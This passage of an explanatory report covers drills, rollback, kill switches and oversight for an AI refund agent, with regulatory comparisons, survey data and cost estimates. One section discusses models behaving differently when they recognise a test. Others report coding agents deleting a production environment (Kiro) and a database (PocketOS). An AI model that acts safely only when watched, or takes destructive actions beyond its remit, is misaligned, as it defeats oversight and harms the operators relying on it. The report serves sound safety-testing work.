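A pass applies to the system that the retailer tested. If the retailer passes in October and lets the agent issue store vouchers in November, the test will not have covered cancelling a voucher that a customer has already spent. Old code can also become dangerous when the messages it receives change, as happened at Knight Capital. Li and colleagues note that if an agent's failure rate could change arbitrarily between trials, earlier trials would provide no information about the next one.

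Most changes are less drastic and put only part of the test result in doubt. New wording in the prompt may change the agent's decisions but does not affect the backups. A new tool needs its own undo procedure. A new payment provider affects almost everything, from looking up unanswered requests to the clerks' log-ins. The retailer may not hear about some changes, such as when an outside company adjusts the model it hosts.

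Removing supervision is also a change. Suppose a clerk reviews every refund after the restart, and the retailer stops the reviews once 59 in a row have been correct. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record describes the agent while it is under review. If reviewers catch the bad cases, the record partly reflects their work and doesn't show how often the agent will fail without them.

### Why one replay does not cover the next run

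An unchanged agent can also handle the same case differently from one run to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model's output and to changes in its context and environment.

Suppose the restored refund agent still approves 2% of the cases it should refuse. It would have about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of getting through a replay of the 40 wrong cases without a mistake. If half of the live desk's 60 cases an hour were ones it should refuse, it would send a wrong refund every 100 minutes on average.

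Replaying each of the 40 cases ten times would expose more of this variation. But as with Xu's reused cases, the 400 runs would not count as 400 independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same objection to repeated attempts at one task. The retailer needs repeats to check the agent's consistency, and new cases to find mistakes that the original 40 don't trigger.

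### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which uses simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, so it may not have caused the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

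If the refund agent does react to tests, it might check returns more carefully in staging than at the live desk. That would weaken the evidence from the replay of the 40 cases and from any test of whether the agent stops when asked or reports its own mistakes. Finding no mention of a test in its reasoning wouldn't rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

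This problem affects tests of backups and credentials much less. The model's conclusions about its surroundings don't change whether a database loads, and the payment provider rejects a revoked key regardless of them. Once the agent is off, its behavior can't affect how well the clerks decide cases. The retailer should therefore rely on controls that work without the agent's cooperation wherever it can, and use shadow runs and canaries to check the agent's decisions on real cases.

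### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim after a pass | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "We can restore the customer database." | Repeated automated restores of a full-size copy, with checks on recent orders |
| "Recovery fails less than 5% of the time." | 59 independent passes under realistic conditions, which is feasible for restores but not for full drills |
| "We can stop the agent." | No new requests at the provider after the stop, in tests with sub-agents and retry jobs running |
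| "We would notice a fault quickly." | Invented wrong decisions added to ordinary spot checks on unannounced days, including faults that affect only some cases |
| "The restored agent decides correctly." | Many varied cases, each run several times, followed by a shadow run and a canary |
| "We have found the agent's main kinds of failure." | Thousands of cases resembling live use, with new kinds of failure now rare |
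| "We can get the money back." | Test recalls of real payments, the provider's contract terms and the results of past repayment requests |
| "Clerks can run the desk." | Surprise drills with whoever is on shift, and an hour serving real customers |
| "We can repair damage found late." | A drill with a fault several weeks old, later work that depends on it, and only the backups that would still exist |
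| "We can cope if other systems or firms fail too." | A drill without the shared suppliers, and staff or support that the retailer has reserved by contract |
| "Last quarter's pass still applies." | A list of every change since then, and new tests of the parts affected |

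## When organisations run these tests and who requires them

The retailer can probably decide when to test its refund desk. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must by law test their recovery plans every year, but shops have no such duty. The European Union's AI Act will impose some related duties for high-risk systems. Most of the other rules are standards for government agencies, official advice, or guidance from cloud companies. An insurer or a payment provider could still require tests in its contract with the retailer.

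### When to test

Since a pass covers only the system that the retailer tested, most tests should follow a change.

| Occasion | Test at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Before the first release | A full drill in staging |
| Before the agent gets more money, tools or independence | A new timing of the stop, and an undo test for anything new |
| After a change of prompt | A replay of past cases, and a return to the old prompt |
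| After a change of model | The same replay several times over, with lost payment replies and a crash just after a payment |
| After a change to an existing tool | A check of its undo procedure, or a full drill if the tool moves money |
| On a fixed schedule | A tabletop exercise every quarter and a full drill every six months |
| After an incident | A test of each repair, then a replay of the incident in staging |

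The first full drill is easiest before the agent goes live, because the clerks still settle refunds every day, their log-ins work, and they can carry on if the drill goes badly. At this point the retailer has no earlier version of the agent that it knows to work, so it can only practise handing refunds back to people. It has to wait until it has a second version to test version rollback.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent more independence in steps, and taking some of it back after failures. Each step also raises the cost of a fault. Let a be the largest refund the agent may pay, r the number of cases it handles per minute, and t the minutes from the start of a fault until the agent stops. The most money it can wrongly send, E, is:

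E = a × r × t

In the drill, the agent stopped 40 minutes after the fault began. At one refund a minute and a limit of $100 per refund, it could pay out at most $4,000 in that time. Raising the limit to $500 would increase the maximum to $20,000. To keep it at $4,000 with the higher limit, staff would have to stop the agent within 8 minutes of the start of the fault, but in the drill they took 15 minutes just to decide on the stop and carry it out. The retailer should speed up the stop before it raises the limit, or have a clerk approve every refund above $100.

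Most prompt changes don't justify a full drill. AWS recommends automatic checks for low-risk changes and review by experts and business owners for high-risk ones. Small fixes wait for weeks if a formal review board must examine every change, but if all changes get only a quick sign-off, nobody looks closely when an agent gains autonomy.

Automatic updates to a hosted model are harder to plan for. *Statement 35* of the AI technical standard that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote for the federal government includes these updates, and ways to disable them, among the usual checks before a release. The retailer should stay on a fixed model version where the host allows it. Otherwise, replaying a few dozen past cases every morning would give it some chance of noticing a change the same day.

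Passwords expire and clerks leave even when the agent hasn't changed, so the retailer also needs to run tests on a fixed schedule. The quarterly and half-yearly intervals in the table come from AWS. The retailer might hold one of its two full drills in November, before the Christmas returns arrive.

A real incident gives the retailer the same measurements as a drill if somebody records the times. The retailer could then postpone its next scheduled drill, but it would still have to test the repairs. It should also check whether its other agents have the same weakness, such as a key that grants more access than its owner thought.

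### Who owns the result and who may halt a release

The manager of the refund desk should be responsible for the result, because he answers for wrong refunds and knows how long customers can wait. He agrees the limits before the drill and makes sure someone fixes any defects afterwards. He shouldn't decide whether the agent may go live, and neither should the engineers who built it or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

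*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, shows how a firm can divide these roles. A person designated by senior management must authorise every new trading system and every substantial update. Each year, the firm's risk managers write a report on its trading systems, approval process and continuity arrangements. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report. Senior management then approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

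A shop without a risk department could still copy the main idea by requiring its finance director to read the drill results and sign off on each release of the refund agent. The Digital Transformation Agency's rules for agents require Australian agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's behaviour and decisions. That duty is useful after something has gone wrong, but an agency still has to decide who can block a release beforehand.

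Anyone on shift should be able to stop a running agent, but deciding whether to halt a release is slower and involves more options. The refund desk failed its drill partly because the agent sent 40 wrong refunds in 40 minutes, and the limit was 20. At half speed, or 30 cases an hour, it would send 20 in the same time. Once staff have repaired the other defects, the finance director could therefore release the agent at that speed, with clerks handling the remaining cases, until the retailer can detect faults sooner.

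### The law for trading firms

The trading regulation is older than today's AI agents, but it combines more of the necessary tests than any of the newer documents. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must test its algorithms for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from production. It must also review and test its continuity arrangements every year. These must cover the loss of systems, staff and outside suppliers, and include another way to manage open orders and positions.

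The kill function can't reverse a completed trade. But if the payment provider held refunds for one hour, the retailer could build a similar function to cancel all 40 wrong refunds with one command.

The firm's yearly tests must include runs at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. For the refund desk, that would mean 120 cases an hour instead of 60. With the same three clerks and half-hour delay, the backlog after four hours would be 120 × 0.5 + (120 − 30) × 3.5 = 375 cases, compared with 135 at the normal peak. A retailer that tests only at 60 cases an hour won't learn how large the backlog could get in a busy week in January.

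Firms must also have a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. This addresses the kind of repetition that caused Knight Capital's losses. A similar throttle could stop the refund agent after 15 approvals in a row. The faulty version would then have sent 15 wrong refunds instead of 40, even if nobody had been watching. If the agent normally approves half of its cases, each independently of the others, and handles 60 an hour around the clock, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every 65,534 cases, or every six and a half weeks.

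The comparison with trading has limits. A firm can often sell shares it bought by mistake, at a loss, whereas the retailer depends on its customers' goodwill to get refunds back. The regulation also requires people only to manage what the algorithm left open, not to take over its trading. At the refund desk, that would cover the three unanswered payments but not the new customers.

### The AI Act

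The AI Act is also law, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A refund agent probably falls into neither group.

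*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Reversing an instruction to pay doesn't bring back the money. It is also unclear what a safe state would be for an agent with three unanswered payment requests.

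*Article 15*, in the Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Their makers "may" achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, so the Act doesn't require such plans.

In the European Commission's text, Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on sale or into service, to ensure that it complies with the requirements in that part of the Act. The stop function is one of those requirements, so it must be tested. But the articles don't require the company that uses the system to rehearse with its own staff, so employees might not know where to find the stop button even if the supplier has shown that it works in a laboratory.

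### Standards, advice and vendor guidance

The Australian standard distinguishes what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. In Statement 33, the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to plan how to keep critical systems running during disruptions. This includes "testing business continuity plans for relevance", which an agency could arguably do by discussing the plan in a meeting, without a live test. Statement 35 also requires phased release and readiness checks. Statement 34 recommends but does not require a staging environment that mirrors production.

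Rollback is also recommended, not required. In *Statement 36*, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends an automatic return to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure, and human analysis of any other failure. The refund fault would probably need human analysis, because it sets off no technical alarm. The statement deals almost entirely with version rollback. It calls for agencies to limit data corruption, but includes no procedure for undoing the system's effects on the outside world and no rehearsal of the rollback.

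In June 2026, the agency published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. It describes this as best-practice guidance, although many of the criteria are things agencies "must" do. For example, it requires fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks, minimum technical requirements for kill switches, and a link between each kill switch and the operational controls. The evaluation criteria require tests of an agent's decisions, tools, environment and memory, but not of rollback or takeover by staff. An agency could therefore meet the evaluation criteria without ever testing its kill switch.

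The addendum is also inconsistent about recovery. In the introduction, the agency recommends rollback and a return to the "last known safe state", and refers readers to a criterion on decommissioning, but that criterion covers only shutting down the agent and removing or reusing its memory, tools and logs. Deleting the logs too early could make it harder to work out which refunds were wrong.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners is advisory. The agencies recommend developing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise, and regularly testing response plans and teams. They don't specify a testing interval or recommend a drill in which people do the agent's work. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks reduces the need for such a drill. An agent that pays refunds without approval would probably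 fall outside that category unless the amounts were very small.

AWS gives the most detailed schedule for these tests. Its guidance is voluntary, and some of it recommends products that AWS sells. It describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company rolls back by reinstalling an old version by hand and has never practised doing so. At the highest, it rehearses rollback every quarter and the procedure is "provably correct". Quarterly rehearsals can't prove that, because even if all four in a year pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 53%.

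| Document | Status | Recovery measures | Required or recommended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Regulation 2017/589 | Law for investment firms | Kill function, shutdown, continuity arrangements | Continuity test every year |
| European Commission, AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stop function, power to override or reverse output | System test before sale or use; no staff drill |
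| European Commission, AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Resilience to faults; backup plans optional | System test before sale or use; no separate test of backup plans |
| Digital Transformation Agency, Statements 33–36 | Government standard | Continuity plans, phased release, staging, version rollback | Test of continuity plans "for relevance"; no rollback rehearsal |
| Digital Transformation Agency, agentic addendum | Government standard, presented as best practice | Kill switches, automatic rollback, human intervention | Tests of the agent; no rollback or takeover drill |
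| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Version rollback, reversibility, incident response | Regular tests of incident response; no takeover drill |
| AWS | Vendor guidance | Manual runbooks, version rollback | Tabletops and rollbacks every quarter, full drills every six months |

### How many organisations test

The available surveys suggest that testing is rare, though they are weak evidence. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a study by the analyst firm theCUBE Research of 25 enterprise technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, but only four of the 25 had tested an AI or agent incident scenario, so at least 15 of the 19 were using agents without having tested one. Dave Vellante, theCUBE Research's chief analyst, compared this with companies that used to practise switching to a backup system but not switching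 back.

None of the 19 let agents carry out high-risk actions without human involvement. A person who approves actions all day will sometimes approve a wrong one, so recovery still needs practice, though some of the 19 may have thought approval made it less urgent. Eleven of the 25 also admitted that they could not always fully reconstruct what an agent had done across several systems. EU investment firms, by contrast, must be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order they send.

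Even if the 25 leaders were a random sample, the share of organisations that have "tested an incident scenario" could be between about 5% and 36%. That phrase could also mean a two-hour conversation, so fewer than four may have held a full drill. TheCUBE Research did the study for a summit that its sister studio broadcast, and Faye's article appeared on the same group's news site.

Rubrik, which sells recovery products, has published more dramatic figures through its research arm, Rubrik Zero Labs. SC Media reported that 81% of IT and security leaders said agents take more time to audit and monitor than they save. The share who expected recovery from a cyber incident to take at least a day rose from 18% in 2024 to 38% in 2026, and a third expected recovery from incidents involving agents to take even longer. Nearly nine in ten wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions without restoring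 whole systems.

SC Media gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The wording matters because almost anyone would say yes to an undo feature if the question didn't mention its price. The recovery times are respondents' expectations, so they don't establish how long a recovery takes. Kavitha Mariappan, Rubrik's chief transformation officer, argued that organisations should make recovery a condition of deploying any agent. The advice is sensible, although Rubrik profits from it, but the survey can't show how often organisations already follow it.

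### The Kiro outage

Four people familiar with a December 2025 outage at AWS told the *Financial Times* that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

Amazon disputes that account. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it called the interruption brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the event in mainland China.

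Amazon employees also told the *Financial Times* about a second outage, which involved another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The argument returned in March over different incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody removed the reference to AI before a meeting to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion gives some reason to doubt Amazon's public account, but the early draft may also have been wrong.

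Both explanations of the December outage could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and misconfigured permissions may have allowed it to. The same combination caused the loss at PocketOS. Engineers could test for both problems at once by giving the agent its production permissions in an isolated copy of the production environment and seeing what it deletes.

Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. A second engineer might well have stopped this deletion, but peer review doesn't speed up recovery when a bad change gets through. Amazon advises its customers to rehearse recovery, yet its own took 13 hours, if that figure is right.

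### What the tests cost

The retailer can estimate the yearly cost of its tests in working hours.

| Item | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Two full drills, each with 15 people for 6 hours and 60 hours of preparation | 300 |
| Four tabletop exercises, each with 8 people for 2 hours | 64 |
| Three clerks who each settle real cases for an hour a week | 156 |
| Total | 520 |

At $40 an hour, this comes to $20,800, not counting the staging environment. Keeping three clerks on permanent standby, at 1,800 working hours each, would add 5,400 hours, or $216,000, and cover only one shift a day. The retailer should instead train people who normally do other work and agree beforehand which of their tasks can wait.

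The losses from the 40-minute fault don't justify spending even the smaller sum. If the average refund is $80, the 39 wrong payments come to $3,120, and staff in the drill recovered 35 of them. Faults like this would have to happen many times a year for the tests to pay for themselves.

But suppose a fault starts on Friday evening and nobody notices it for 60 hours. At an average of 30 wrong refunds an hour, the agent sends out 1,800 refunds worth $144,000. If 60% of the customers repay, the retailer loses $57,600. Contacting all the customers takes 600 hours at 20 minutes each, which costs $24,000. The total is $81,600, so the tests would pay for themselves if they prevented one such weekend every four years.

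Other safeguards may prevent it more cheaply than drills. A program that compares each refund with the warehouse's list of returned goods would catch this fault on Friday evening, and an engineer might write it in a few days. A daily limit on total refunds would also help. Once the retailer has both, less damage is possible, so each drill prevents less. The retailer should therefore build these safeguards first and use the drills to find out whether they work and what they miss.

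These figures leave out the cost of angering customers, which is hard to estimate, and the savings from the agent, which are large at this desk. If requests average 30 an hour around the clock and a clerk settles ten an hour, the agent does the work of three clerks, or 26,280 hours a year. The tests use about 2% of that. A retailer that finds this too expensive probably can't afford to supervise the agent either.

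### Lighter tests for low-risk agents

The same 520 hours would not be worth spending on an agent that saves 500. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that books meeting rooms. If it books one room for two teams, somebody will notice on arrival, and staff can change the booking themselves. If the agent is off for a week, people can book rooms directly in the calendar. The retailer could test the off switch once a year, have two people read through a one-page runbook, and rely on the calendar system's ordinary backup tests.

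Running a full drill for every minor agent costs money, and it will also lead staff to treat drills as paperwork, including the one for the refund desk. The main rules allow for differences in risk. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures that match a system's risks, autonomy and context, and the trading regulation scales continuity arrangements to the nature, size and complexity of a firm's business.

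An organisation can misjudge an agent as low-risk if it considers only the effect of losing it. AWS recommends ranking business processes by that effect and writing runbooks for the most important first. This works for outages, but it would rank a coding agent with a routine job near the bottom, since a firm can do without one for a week. PocketOS lost its production database to such an agent. A retailer should rank its agents by the worst damage they could do with their credentials as well as by the effect of losing them.

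| Agent | Worst likely result | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Books meeting rooms, with access only to the room calendar | Double bookings | Off switch and runbook once a year |
| Drafts emails that clerks check and send | A clerk overlooks a mistake | The same, plus regular spot checks of sent emails |
| Changes customer records but can't move money | Hundreds of false entries | Stop and undo tests every six months, and frequent automatic restores |
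| Pays refunds without approval | Large payments that customers may not return | The full programme |

An agent should move down the table as soon as it gains a permission, even if its job stays the same. Its keys may already allow more than the retailer thinks. An engineer can check this for the room-booking agent in ten minutes by trying to delete a customer record with a staging key that has the same rights.
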